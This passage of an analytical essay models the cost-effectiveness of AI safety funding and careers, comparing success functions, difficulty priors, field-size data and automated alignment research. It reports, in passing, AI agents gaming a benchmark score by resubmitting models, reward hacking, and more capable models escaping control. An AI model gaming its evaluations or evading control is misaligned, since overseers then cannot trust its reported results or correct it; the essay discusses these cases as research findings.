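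The model has no prices, so it doesn't produce a cost in dollars. Gan instead measures the services that customers lose. The cut in risk from 75% to 51% works out at about 11 percentage points per month's worth of average services lost, but the last services given up reduce risk by less. Converting the hazard figures gives about 7 points per month's worth at the margin, if customers can use all the compute that becomes free once the final system is finished. Turning this into dollars per basis point would require a value for the lost services, and the result would still depend on the 75% and 40% judgements.

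*Safety tax functions* lets required effort rise or fall as AI advances, but it doesn't calculate risk. It defines the "safety tax" as the investment developers need in safety relative to their investment in capabilities, and argues that the highest required ratio matters most. If developers never need more than 0.1%, coordination should be fairly easy, while a ratio of 1,000 would require very serious coordination. A sudden peak may also be harder to meet than a gradual one. The function gives no probability of success when investment falls below the required ratio, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of an extra dollar.

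### Adding a rising requirement to a success function

Suppose a modeller wants to add a rising requirement to one of the philanthropic or career models. The simplest formula is:

M(C) = M₀ × (C/C₀)^β

C is the capability of AI when people need the solution, M(C) is the effort required at that level, and M₀ is the effort required at the starting level C₀. This β sets how fast the required effort grows with capability, and it is different from the β in the growth economists' formula. If β is 0, the required effort is fixed, and if β is 1, it doubles whenever capability doubles. Below, k stands for (C/C₀)^β, the factor by which the required effort has grown.

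#### With a log-uniform prior

Under a log-uniform prior, the requirement lies between a and b at the starting level of capability. If every possible requirement grows by the factor k, the range becomes ka to kb. The chance that a total effort of X is enough is then:

P(X) = ln(X/ka) / ln(kb/ka) = [ln(X/a) − ln k] / ln(b/a)

The factor k cancels from the denominator because both ends of the range move together. It remains in the numerator as a constant, ln k, which lowers the chance of success by the same amount for every X. A constant has no slope, so the gain from one more unit of effort is the same as before:

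P′(X) = 1 / (X × ln(b/a))

With the earlier range of 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years and a total effort of 10,000, a fourfold rise in the requirement lowers the chance of success from 50% to 35%, but another researcher-year still adds 1 in 92,000. The cost of a basis point hasn't changed, so a donor who looks only at that figure can't tell that the problem has become four times harder. The formula holds only while X is within the range. If the requirement grows by more than a factor of 100, X falls below the range, the chance of success is zero, and a little more effort adds nothing.

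Users of Dewey and Cotton-Barratt's calculator can go wrong by overlooking the same cancellation. In this example, the total risk R is 50% and doubling the work averts 15% of the remaining bad scenarios. After the fourfold rise, R is 65% and doubling averts 11.6%, so the product is 7.5 percentage points both times. A user who becomes more pessimistic and raises R to 65% without lowering the other input to 11.6% would overestimate the value of a career by 30%.

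#### With a log-normal prior

A log-normal prior has a peak, and the rising requirement moves it. Let M₀ be the median requirement at the starting level of capability and σ the width of the distribution in orders of magnitude. Using logarithms to base 10:

P(X) = Φ(z), where z = (log X − log M₀ − log k) / σ

Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. The slope of P is:

P′(X) = φ(z) / (2.3 × X × σ)

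Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Since z contains k, the slope changes when the requirement rises. Dividing the new slope by the old one gives:

Change in marginal gain = e^(z₀d − d²/2), where d = (log k) / σ

The starting value of z, before the requirement rises, is z₀. The table shows a fourfold rise with σ = 1.

| Effort so far, relative to the old median | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Marginal gain, as a multiple of the old one |
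|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 16% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Equal | 50% | 27% | 0.83 |
| Ten times | 84% | 65% | 1.52 |

A field that was far from success gets less than half as much from the next dollar, because the peak has moved further away. A field that had probably done enough gets more, because it is back near the steep part of the curve. The two effects balance when effort is √k times the old median, here twice that median. With σ = 1.7, Dickens's value, the multiples in the last column are 0.76, 0.94 and 1.16. A wider bell curve is flatter near its centre, so it behaves more like the log-uniform prior, and the value of the next dollar changes less.

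#### Slowing capability and keeping pace

Even with a log-uniform prior, a rising requirement changes the value of slowing AI development. P(X) depends on ln X − β × ln C, so lowering capability at the deadline by 1% helps as much as β% more safety effort. With β = 0.5, halving that capability has the same effect as 41% more effort. A model with a fixed requirement counts only any extra research time that a slower pace allows, so it undervalues slowing AI development relative to funding research, even where its figure for research is correct.

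The field's chances improve over time only if its total effort grows faster than the required effort. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. If C is compute and total effort grows by 21% a year, the rate for the technical side of the field, the chances improve only if β is below about 0.14. With β = 0.25, the required effort grows by 41% a year and the chance of success in the example falls by about 1.7 percentage points a year. Nobody has measured β, and its value depends on the scale the modeller uses for C.

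### Should the requirement be fixed?

The lack of a scale is a good reason for modellers who prefer a fixed effort requirement to leave capability out. A cost-effectiveness model for a donor or a student already depends on several guesses, and a rising requirement adds at least two more. With a log-uniform prior, the extra guesses wouldn't change the headline figure for research.

A fixed requirement also makes sense when the question concerns one moment. Dewey and Cotton-Barratt ask what would avert a catastrophe from the first potentially risky systems. Those systems will have a particular level of capability, so one amount of effort is required, although nobody knows how much. A modeller can account for uncertainty about that capability by widening the range of possible requirements. A student with 3.6 working years before AGI may have little reason to model anything more complex.

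This argument is weaker if better systems quickly replace the first human-level AI. A method that is just good enough for the first system may fail on the next one a few months later, so the field would have to meet a series of requirements. Cotton-Barratt's planned model for the Global Priorities Project was meant to cover this possibility, among other uncertainties.

Some people expect methods to carry over from one generation of AI to the next. Gan's baseline similarly assumes that knowledge never loses value as capabilities grow, although the paper also tests cases where it does. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures including how well they follow their developers' specifications. AI may also make safety work more productive. *Agreements Have a Clock* lets the knowledge gained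 from a month of safety research depend on how capable the AI is, and Gan suggests that a very capable system still under human control could help align its successors. If these effects are strong enough, the human effort required might fall.

People who expect required effort to rise can accept much of that evidence. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, alignment has improved too little to match the higher stakes of more capable AI. Developers still haven't solved dishonesty, reward hacking (when a system exploits flaws in how they score it) or vulnerability to deliberate attacks. They also need to align systems in settings beyond a single model in an isolated conversation. Gan expects more capable models to be more likely to pursue goals their developers didn't intend and better able to escape control. Past research could therefore remain just as valuable and still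 not be enough.

The pessimistic position is that current research won't work on future systems at all. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* notes that the value of a career is then close to zero. In the formulas above, the requirement becomes so large that X falls below the whole range. A modeller who assumes a fixed requirement and a log-uniform prior would miss that change until it had happened, because the marginal gain stays constant until X leaves the range and then drops to zero.

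The disagreement may partly be about different costs. *Safety tax functions* includes both the upfront cost of research and the cost of applying its results to each system in cumulative safety investment. The research might carry over almost completely to new systems, so a fixed requirement might describe it well. But each new system would still have to be tested, monitored and secured, and the cost of this could keep growing with the number of systems and their capabilities. Most of the philanthropic and career models estimate only the value of research or of an extra researcher, so they leave out the cost most likely to rise.

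## How far do the headline figures move when the difficulty assumption changes?

The published models use different units and assign different values to a good outcome, so their results are hard to compare directly. The example below applies several success functions to one invented case to show the effect of the difficulty assumption. Its inputs do not come from any published model.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, the safety field will spend $10 billion in total, and a donor adds $100 million. The grant raises total effort by 1%.

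### One grant, several success functions

If the remaining risk is 10% and each doubling of effort removes 10% of it, the grant's 1% increase in effort is 0.0144 of a doubling. The grant then removes 10% × 10% × 0.0144, or about 1.4 basis points of risk, at $70 million per basis point.

The other functions need one more step. If P(X) is the chance that a total effort of X is enough, the remaining risk is the chance that effort falls short, multiplied by the chance that falling short leads to catastrophe. The example sets that last number so that the remaining risk is always 10%. The gain from a grant of size m is then:

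Gain = 10% × [P(X + m) − P(X)] / [1 − P(X)]

In the table below, "ten times harder" means multiplying every amount of money in the assumption by ten. The S-curve also becomes a tenth as steep, so the whole curve stretches. In the doubling model, which has no required amount, each doubling removes a tenth as much risk.

| Success function | Starting assumption | Basis points from the grant | If ten times harder | Factor lost |
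|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform requirement | $100 million to $1 trillion | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Log-normal requirement, sigma of 1 | Median of $10 billion | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Doubling model | 10% of remaining risk per doubling | 1.4 | 0.14 | 10 |
| Saturating exponential | Each $10 billion halves the risk | 6.9 | 0.69 | 10 |
| S-curve on a linear scale | 50% chance at $10 billion, steepness of 0.4 per $1 billion | 20 | 0.11 | 190 |
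| Log-normal requirement, sigma of 0.3 | Median of $10 billion | 11.5 | 0.02 | 500 |

Sigma is in orders of magnitude. Under the starting assumptions, every row costs less than the $100 million per basis point that Zhang was comfortable paying. If the problem is ten times harder, only the log-uniform and wide log-normal rows stay below that figure, and the narrow log-normal row rises to about $4.4 billion per basis point.

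Duffy's comparison with bednets gives a lower bar. If only people in the next century or two count, a project must reduce risk by about 0.15 basis points per $100 million to be ten times as good as the Against Malaria Foundation. The harder S-curve and narrow log-normal models fall below this bar, and the harder doubling model almost exactly meets it. A donor's choice between AI safety and malaria nets could therefore depend on which function they use, even if they assume the same risk and total spending.

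The harder log-uniform row gives 1.4, the same as the doubling model's starting figure, because the row's range now ends at $10 trillion, or 1,000 times current effort. Under a log-uniform prior with that range, each doubling averts 10% of the remaining failures. Anyone who starts with the doubling model has therefore already assumed quite a hard problem.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues for a floor of about 1% per doubling in a doubling model, which would keep the grant above 0.14 basis points. In the comments, one person imagined a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it, and argued that the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours should usually be above 1% because they might find a trick. Another commenter replied that the chance may well be below 1% if the student has tried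 every tool they know and can't learn new ones. The first person came to think that it depends on whether the student can learn new material, and that an academic field seems less likely to get stuck than one student. This seems a fair argument for a floor, but it is weaker for someone who thinks alignment researchers have run out of promising ideas.

### Why the same change costs a factor of 3 or a factor of 500

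The two log-normal rows have the same median but differ in how sure the estimator is about it. The 80% interval for required effort runs from about $520 million to $190 billion with a sigma of 1, and from about $4 billion to $24 billion with a sigma of 0.3.

Raising the median from $10 billion to $100 billion moves it by one order of magnitude. This is one sigma for the wide belief, but 3.3 sigmas for the narrow one. The height of a bell curve z sigmas from its centre is e^(−z²/2) times its height at the centre, so the loss grows very quickly with distance:

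| | Sigma of 1 | Sigma of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the new median | 1 sigma | 3.3 sigmas |
| Height of the curve, relative to its centre | 0.61 | 0.004 |
| Chance that $10 billion is already enough | 16% | 1 in 2,300 |
| Gain, relative to the starting case | 0.36 | 0.002 |

The gain falls slightly further than the height of the curve because the example keeps the total risk at 10%. When effort is less likely to be enough, each failure must therefore be less likely to lead to catastrophe. For the wide belief, the chance of catastrophe after a failure drops from 20% to about 12%.

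A real pessimist would probably not make that adjustment. If the chance stays at 20%, the risk rises from 10% to about 17%, and the grant removes 2.1 basis points of risk instead of 1.2. A tenfold rise in the requirement then reduces the grant's effect by a factor of only 1.6. For the narrow belief, keeping the chance at 20% lowers the factor from about 500 to about 250, so the main result stays the same.

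The estimate changes less under the wide belief because that belief always puts some probability near current effort. The narrow belief doesn't, so confident people who disagree about difficulty can reach extremely different values for the grant. When the median equals current effort, the grant is worth more than three times as much under the narrow belief as under the wide one.

### What moves the published figures

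The next table makes a similar comparison for the published models. The changes in difficulty differ in size because the models allow different changes. The last column gives an input that matters about as much as difficulty, or more.

| Model | A harder problem | Effect on the result | Another influential input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey and Cotton-Barratt | Doubling the work averts 1% of bad scenarios, not 10% | One-tenth of the value per career | Total risk and the size of the community, both in proportion |
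| NunoSempere | The whole range of guesses about what the field has achieved | From $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point | The way he averages the draws |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Chance of any effect of 0.27%, not 2.7% | One-tenth of the value | Half the time until extinction: one-sixteenth of the value, in a long future |
| Dickens | Ten times the hours of work | About 9% lower | Far-future prior with a median of 1, not 100: 84 times lower |
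| Cook and Corlouer | Hard, not easy | Next unit of preparedness adds 0.2 points, not 3.8 | For the best spending rate, when AGI arrives |
| Jones | A year of GDP removes 10% of the removable risk, not 50% | Best spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero | Initial risk of 0.1%, not 1%: also zero |
| Gooen and Shovelain | Safety needs 15 times as much research as AGI, not 10 | Required output triples | Capability research by outsiders, in proportion |
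| Gan, with a cap on monthly risk | Safety research less than 57% as productive as assumed | No plan meets both limits | No extra year of delay: the minimum rises to about 96% |

Difficulty has the most influence in models that stop at risk reduction per career or per dollar. In Dewey and Cotton-Barratt's calculator, a tenfold error in any input has the same effect, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. Counts of the field differ by a factor of two or three, and serious estimates of the risk mostly lie between 1% and 50%. The share of bad scenarios that a doubling averts probably has the widest range, since it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 100%, or lower if the floor above is wrong.

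The value of the future dominates the result once a model counts people who might live thousands of years from now. A commenter on the 2023 tool thought that surviving the dangerous period was worth the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy human lives. Another replied that, with a population of today's size, this would require extinction risk per century to fall to about 10⁻⁶⁰, and that people rarely consider how unlikely such a low risk might be.

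The second commenter added that the answer depends on the shape of the prior. Under a Pareto prior with a tail index of 1, futures worth around 10⁷⁰ lives contribute no more to the average than futures worth around 10⁵⁰, because they are proportionally less likely. Under a log-uniform prior, they contribute 10²⁰ times as much, a difference too large for any estimate of alignment difficulty to offset. For someone comparing AI safety with malaria nets on these terms, the assumption about the distant future determines the answer. It matters much less to someone choosing between two AI safety projects, because it multiplies the value of both by the same amount.

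The results of Dickens's model depend almost entirely on its prior. He found that raising the prior's sigma from 0.5 to 0.75 made far-future effects look about 100 times more important. A tenfold change in the hours of work seems to have a tiny effect by comparison, although the model's ranking of AI safety against animal advocacy would reverse if he became much more certain about those hours.

The models from Jones, Gan, and Gooen and Shovelain have thresholds, so their results may change little over a wide range of difficulty and then change completely. With Jones's published formula, an optimist and a pessimist could both recommend spending several percent of GDP, while someone slightly more pessimistic would recommend spending nothing. Reporting how much the result changes for a 10% change in an input would miss this, so it is more useful to report how far the input is from the threshold.

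In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best spending rate depends on timing about as much as on difficulty. The chance of success also depends on whether funders can see AGI coming. With a short "fire alarm", in which the funder spends 10% of its money in the last six months before AGI, the discounted chance of success is 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it is 56% higher. At least when timelines are short, these gains are about as large as the gain from replacing steady spending of 4% a year with the best schedule.

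### The shape of the formula

Most arguments about difficulty are about a number, such as the median requirement or the share of risk that a doubling removes. A model's structure, meaning which quantities it includes and how it connects them, gets less attention but can change the answer by just as much.

In the log-normal case with a sigma of 1 and a median of $10 billion, the grant removes 3.4 basis points. Now suppose that making AI safe involves three separate problems, that current effort has an even chance of being enough for each, and that the grant raises effort on each by 1%. With these same inputs, the grant removes 1.5 basis points if people must solve all three problems, but 10.3 if solving any one is enough.

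Splitting the requirement into a predictable part and an unknown part changes the answer even more, a case that Cotton-Barratt's essay for the Global Priorities Project warned about. Suppose $9 billion of the $10 billion pays for predictable engineering, and the remaining $1 billion pays for an uncertain search with a median requirement of $1 billion. The chance that $10 billion is enough is still 50%, but the grant now increases spending on the search by 10%, so it removes about 33 basis points, nearly ten times as much as before.

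A modeller can also choose how quickly returns diminish. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that it modelled GiveWell's returns with an isoelastic curve and an exponent of 0.375. Doubling the money cuts the value of the next dollar by 23% on this curve and by half on a logarithmic one. Open Philanthropy later wrote that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

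If both curves remove one percentage point of risk over the next doubling, the $100 million grant removes 1.2 basis points on the isoelastic curve and 1.4 on the logarithmic one. If the field grows to $100 billion, another $100 million removes 0.49 basis points on the isoelastic curve and 0.14 on the logarithmic one, a 3.5-fold difference from the same inputs. A donor deciding this year could therefore ignore the choice of curve, but a foundation planning to spend for decades could not.

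How to model timing is another structural choice. Suppose that without a solution there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, that the catastrophe would come in ten years, and that researchers expect to find a solution in twelve. In a model that uses only these two dates, the solution always arrives too late, so the risk stays at 10% even if researchers find it a year sooner.

If both dates are uncertain, with a standard deviation of four years each, the solution arrives first about 36% of the time. The risk is then 6.4%, and finding the solution a year sooner lowers it by 68 basis points. A model with fixed dates would miss these effects, however carefully the ten and twelve years were estimated. More structure isn't always better, though. The version with uncertain dates assumes that the solution arrives all at once and that time is what limits progress. If money or talent is the real limit,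 its estimates could be precise but misleading.

### When the average is far from the typical case

People often estimate AI risk by multiplying several probabilities, such as the chance that companies build very capable systems, the chance that alignment fails and the chance that nobody can contain the result. When each probability is very uncertain, the mean of the product can be many times its median.

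Suppose catastrophe requires four things to happen, and that each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with the two values equally likely. The average for each is 50%, so the average risk is 50% multiplied by itself four times, or 6.25%. The possible worlds look quite different:

| Number of steps with a 90% probability | Share of possible worlds | Risk in those worlds | Contribution to the average |
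|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 66% | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3% | 1.8 points |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.8% | 0.3 points |
| 0 or 1 | 5 in 16 | 0.1% or less | 0.02 points |

The median risk is 0.8%, an eighth of the average. This is because one low probability in a chain is enough to make the product small, and a high one elsewhere can't offset it.

For a donor who wants to reduce expected risk, the average is the right number for deciding on the grant, because two-thirds of the expected risk comes from the one world in sixteen where catastrophe is likely. The median describes the world people probably live in, but relying on it could lead a donor to dismiss AI risk. In the doubling model above, the $100 million grant removes 0.9 basis points of risk on average, 0.1 in the median world and 9.4 in the most dangerous one.

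The gap between them matters when deciding whether to fund research into which world is the real one. If that research succeeded, people could spend heavily in the dangerous world and little in the others. A model that reports only 6.25% doesn't show that this information would be valuable.

When the factors are log-normal, the gap between the average and the median grows with every factor multiplied in. If the factors are independent and each has a sigma of one order of magnitude, the average is 14 times the median for one factor, about 200 times for a product of two, and about 2,800 times for a product of three. Uncertainty this wide is not unusual for the hours of work that alignment needs or the size of the future. Most back-of-envelope estimates multiply median guesses, so they may be far below the average even if each guess is reasonable.

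Estimates that use averages have the opposite weakness: they depend on the most extreme cases the modeller is willing to include. Excluding the 66% world from the example as too extreme would lower the average risk from 6.25% to 2.3%. Rethink Priorities found that results too rare and extreme to fit on its charts could still account for a large share of a project's expected value, even for less speculative work. Its researchers concluded that a somewhat arbitrary boundary on an input probably makes the model inaccurate. This is partly why the tool's averages for long futures were so unstable.

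### Averaging the cost of success

Averaging cost divided by effect can also mislead people when difficulty is uncertain. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a $10,000 project that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, at $100 each. But Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for Monte Carlo models, gave a mean of $3,400 per life for cost divided by effect. Almost all of that mean comes from the case where the project saves one life, at a cost of $10,000.

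Alignment is especially prone to this error because extra effort sometimes achieves almost nothing. Suppose a donor holds the narrow log-normal belief, with a sigma of 0.3, but can't decide whether the median is $10 billion or $100 billion. The risk is 10% in both cases.

| | Median of $10 billion | Median of $100 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis points from $100 million | 11.5 | 0.02 | 5.8 |
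| Cost per basis point | $8.7 million | $4.4 billion | $2.2 billion |

The grant removes 5.8 basis points on average, so a basis point costs $17 million. Averaging the cost per basis point instead gives $2.2 billion, about 130 times as much. The donor would reject the grant using the second figure, though it looks excellent by the first. NunoSempere's two averages for technical safety research diverged for the same reason. Rethink Priorities avoids this problem by reporting years of healthy life per $1,000, which keeps the uncertain quantity in the numerator.

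The essay originally recommended dividing the average cost by the average effect. Commenters objected that this is wrong when the cost is uncertain. If a project saves one life and is equally likely to cost $10, $1,000 or $10,000, its average cost is $3,670. But a donor with a fixed sum saves far more lives if the cost turns out to be $10, so on average they save one life for about every $30. The author at first defended the original method, because someone who pays for many such projects in full does spend an average of $3,670 per life. In late 2023 the author accepted the correction, because donors almost always give a fixed amount instead of paying whatever a project turns out to cost.

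A philanthropist with $100 million to spend on AI safety should average the effect per dollar across difficulty scenarios. A government committed to solving alignment at any price should instead average the total cost. If it thinks that cost is equally likely to be $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion, it should expect to spend $370 billion.

Another commenter distinguished ignorance from randomness. If each project's result is random, a funder who backs many projects will see the results approach the average. If every project has the same unknown effectiveness, backing more of them doesn't average out the uncertainty. Alignment difficulty is mostly ignorance. If a thousand donors each expect to remove 5.8 basis points, either nearly all of them will remove about 11.5 or nearly all will remove almost nothing. The average is therefore a poor forecast of what will happen, though it is still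 the right guide for a donor who cares only about expected results.

### If the dangerous world is also the hard one

All the calculations above that combine a risk with a difficulty treat the two as unrelated. Rethink Priorities also treated the inputs of its 2023 tool as unrelated, arguing that this may be the best choice when nobody has proposed a particular connection. Dickens assumed zero correlation between an intervention's good and bad far-future effects, although he recognised that they share many inputs.

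The obvious connection between risk and difficulty is that a harder problem also means a higher risk. The table shows how this affects the $100 million grant in two equally likely scenarios, again with a sigma of 0.3. In the easy scenario, the median requirement is $10 billion and the grant removes 1.15% of the remaining risk. In the hard one, the median is $100 billion and the grant removes 0.002%. The average risk is 10% in every row.

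| Connection between risk and difficulty | Risk in the easy scenario | Risk in the hard scenario | Average gain from the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 5.8 basis points |
| The harder problem is riskier | 4% | 16% | 2.3 basis points |
| The harder problem is less risky | 16% | 4% | 9.2 basis points |

If harder problems are riskier, ignoring the connection overstates the grant's value by a factor of 2.5, because most of the danger then lies in the scenario where $100 million makes almost no difference. The last row seems less likely but is possible. Very dangerous systems might fail in obvious ways that give researchers clear evidence, while subtler systems could be both safer and harder to study.

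The size of the error depends on how different the scenarios are. With a sigma of 1, the same 4% and 16% reduce the average gain from 2.3 to 1.7 basis points. This drop is much smaller because the grant still removes some risk in the hard scenario.

Effort may also depend on difficulty, since companies and governments might spend more if a hard problem produces frightening incidents. Suppose that in the hard scenario other funders raise total effort from $10 billion to $50 billion, and the remaining risk is still 16%. Total effort is then closer to the $100 billion median, so the donor's $100 million removes 1.3 basis points of risk in that scenario instead of 0.04. The average gain rises from 2.3 basis points to 3.0. In this case, money from others makes the donor's grant more valuable, the opposite of what the doubling model predicts.

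## What are the difficulty numbers based on?

The $100 million grant in the last comparison had invented inputs. People who publish a model for others to use need real inputs, and for difficulty they have mostly relied on their own judgement.

| Model | Number that represents difficulty | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | $100 million per basis point | Inferred from one intervention he didn't name |
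| Dickens | Sigma of 1.7 for the hours of work | His own judgement |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2.7% chance that a megaproject has any effect | Staff judgement, after the team failed to agree on defaults |
| Cook and Corlouer | 10% chance of success if AGI arrived now | Cook's judgement |
| Jones | A year of GDP removes half of the removable risk | Assumed, then varied at random |
| Careers calculator, 2026 | 5% of the risk per doubling | A forum comment |
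| Gan | A 12-month pause cuts a 75% risk to 40% | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | A diminishing-returns curve for each fund | Staff, outside experts and fund managers |

Most of the headline figures depend on the first six rows, each of which comes from one person or a small team. The 5% in the careers calculator has the weakest support, because it is the lower end of a range that a forum commenter gave without a source.

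Analogies with other research support the shape of the curves more than their level. The steady rates of drug approvals and mathematical proofs fit the doubling rule, but they don't show how much AI risk one doubling removes. The essay on tractability uses this reasoning to estimate a level, but its range is 1% to 100% per doubling.

Data on staff and spending are the strongest evidence in any of the models. They measure E, the effort people make, but not how much effort the problem needs.

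### Asking people what more effort would do

Surveys about AI risk usually ask how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, single out the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the most elaborate such exercise. In this tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters, who have good records of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

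A cost-effectiveness model also needs each person's estimate of the risk if the field had, say, twice the resources. Two experts might both put the risk at 3%, but one might think doubling safety work would lower it to 2.9%, while the other thinks it would fall to 1.5%. The second expert should value safety work 15 times as highly.

The models above use some answers to this second question, but the samples are small. The answers come from one respondent to Zhang, the people close to each of Rethink Priorities' funds, and the AI Futures Project, whose judgement is about a pause rather than a research budget. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt's colleagues in Oxford gave him estimates of timing, relevance and future effort, but not of difficulty.

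### How large is the field now?

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

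The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the other large donors. Its figures add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Another version of the table, from the grantmaking platform Manifund (2026), gives a similar total for 2026 but different figures for individual funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, appears with $350 million in one and $200 million in the other. The higher figure comes from doubling the amount for the first half of the year. Both tables count some money twice when one funder gives through another, and both leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

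The number of people working on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. About 600 of the 1,100 do technical work. The 2025 count covers organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics. Grant money looks set to more than triple in one year, so the field would now appear to be growing much faster to a modeller who measures effort in dollars than to one who counts people.

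Some of the new money may also be hard to spend well. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff say they closed one call for proposals because they lacked the people to run it alongside other work. If good grantmakers are scarce, an extra dollar buys less effort than the average dollar did.

A doubling model depends heavily on the size of the field. Buck Shlegeris guessed in 2016 that about 50 people worked on AI safety, and that figure can stand in for the size of the field in 2015. Suppose the risk is 10%, a doubling removes a tenth of it, and a career costs $6 million, as Denkenberger and colleagues assumed. One more researcher then lowers the risk by 10% × 10% × 1.44 / N, where N is the size of the field.

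| Field size | Chance that one more researcher averts a catastrophe | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (guess from 2016) | 1 in 3,500 | $2 million |
| 1,100 (count from 2025) | 1 in 76,000 | $46 million |
| 3,000 (if "a few thousand" is right) | 1 in 208,000 | $125 million |

An estimate from 2015 that used the field's size at the time would now be too high by a factor of 22. Using total researcher-years instead gives the same factor if the field grew at a steady rate. Dewey and Cotton-Barratt avoided part of this problem by asking for the size of the community when risky AI arrives, but forecasts of that size also go out of date. Denkenberger and colleagues used 500 people, and replacing this with 1,100 raises their estimated cost from $57 million to $125 million per basis point.

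The doubling model also implies that the risk should have fallen. Growth from 50 people to 1,100 is about 4.5 doublings. If each removed a tenth of the remaining risk, a 10% risk in 2016 would be about 6% today. A modeller who estimated 10% then and still does has to explain why the estimate hasn't fallen. Perhaps each doubling achieves less than the model assumes, or the required effort has risen.

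### When AI systems do the research

All these calculations measure effort by the number of people or the money that pays them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the supply of human researchers limits progress on alignment. They built AI agents that outperformed people on one open research problem. If AI systems can do safety research, the number of people no longer measures the effort going into it.

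Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on a wider set of problems. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, try to fix ten failures in small open models:

- sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets a harmful answer
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data
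- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote up a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and got a score from three to five public benchmarks. The method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

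Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas closed 20%. However, Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

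An agent costs about $4 an hour in language model fees, and the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, and one person for eight hours cost $1,200. The $130 doesn't include the chips used for training.

The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after each score and the humans couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. They checked for lost abilities only in maths, general knowledge and following instructions, and didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score.

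Their most important caveat for difficulty estimates is that they chose failures people can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many alignment research tasks are instead fuzzy and hard to supervise, so AI systems could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the research.

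### Which inputs would change?

The cost of a unit of effort, c, decreases for measurable problems. A donor who switches to AI labour before everyone else could get up to 37 times as many hours for the same money, though an hour of an agent's work may be worth less than an hour of a person's.

If the whole field switches, the next dollar loses its advantage under a log-uniform prior. In the earlier example, 10,000 researcher-years gave a 50% chance of success. If the same money bought ten times as much work, the chance would rise to 75%. Each additional unit of work would then add a tenth as much, because total effort would be ten times larger, but each dollar would buy ten times as many units, so the next dollar would add exactly as much as before.

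AI systems that do safety research raise E, the effort that others will make, which lowers the value of a human career. If they add as much work as 9,900 people to a field of 1,100, one more researcher's chance of averting a catastrophe falls from 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 760,000. The chance returns to 1 in 76,000 if that researcher also directs nine AI researchers that wouldn't otherwise have worked on safety.

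Careers spent on the unmeasurable problems could become more valuable. Suppose alignment requires solving one measurable and one unmeasurable problem, that current effort has a 50% chance of being enough for each, and that beliefs about both requirements are log-normal with a sigma of 1 in base-10 logs. The overall chance is 25%. If AI labour raises effort on the measurable problem tenfold, the chance of solving it rises to 84% and the overall chance to 42%. An extra hour on the unmeasurable problem then adds 1.7 times as much to the overall chance as before, because the measurable problem is more likely to be solved too.

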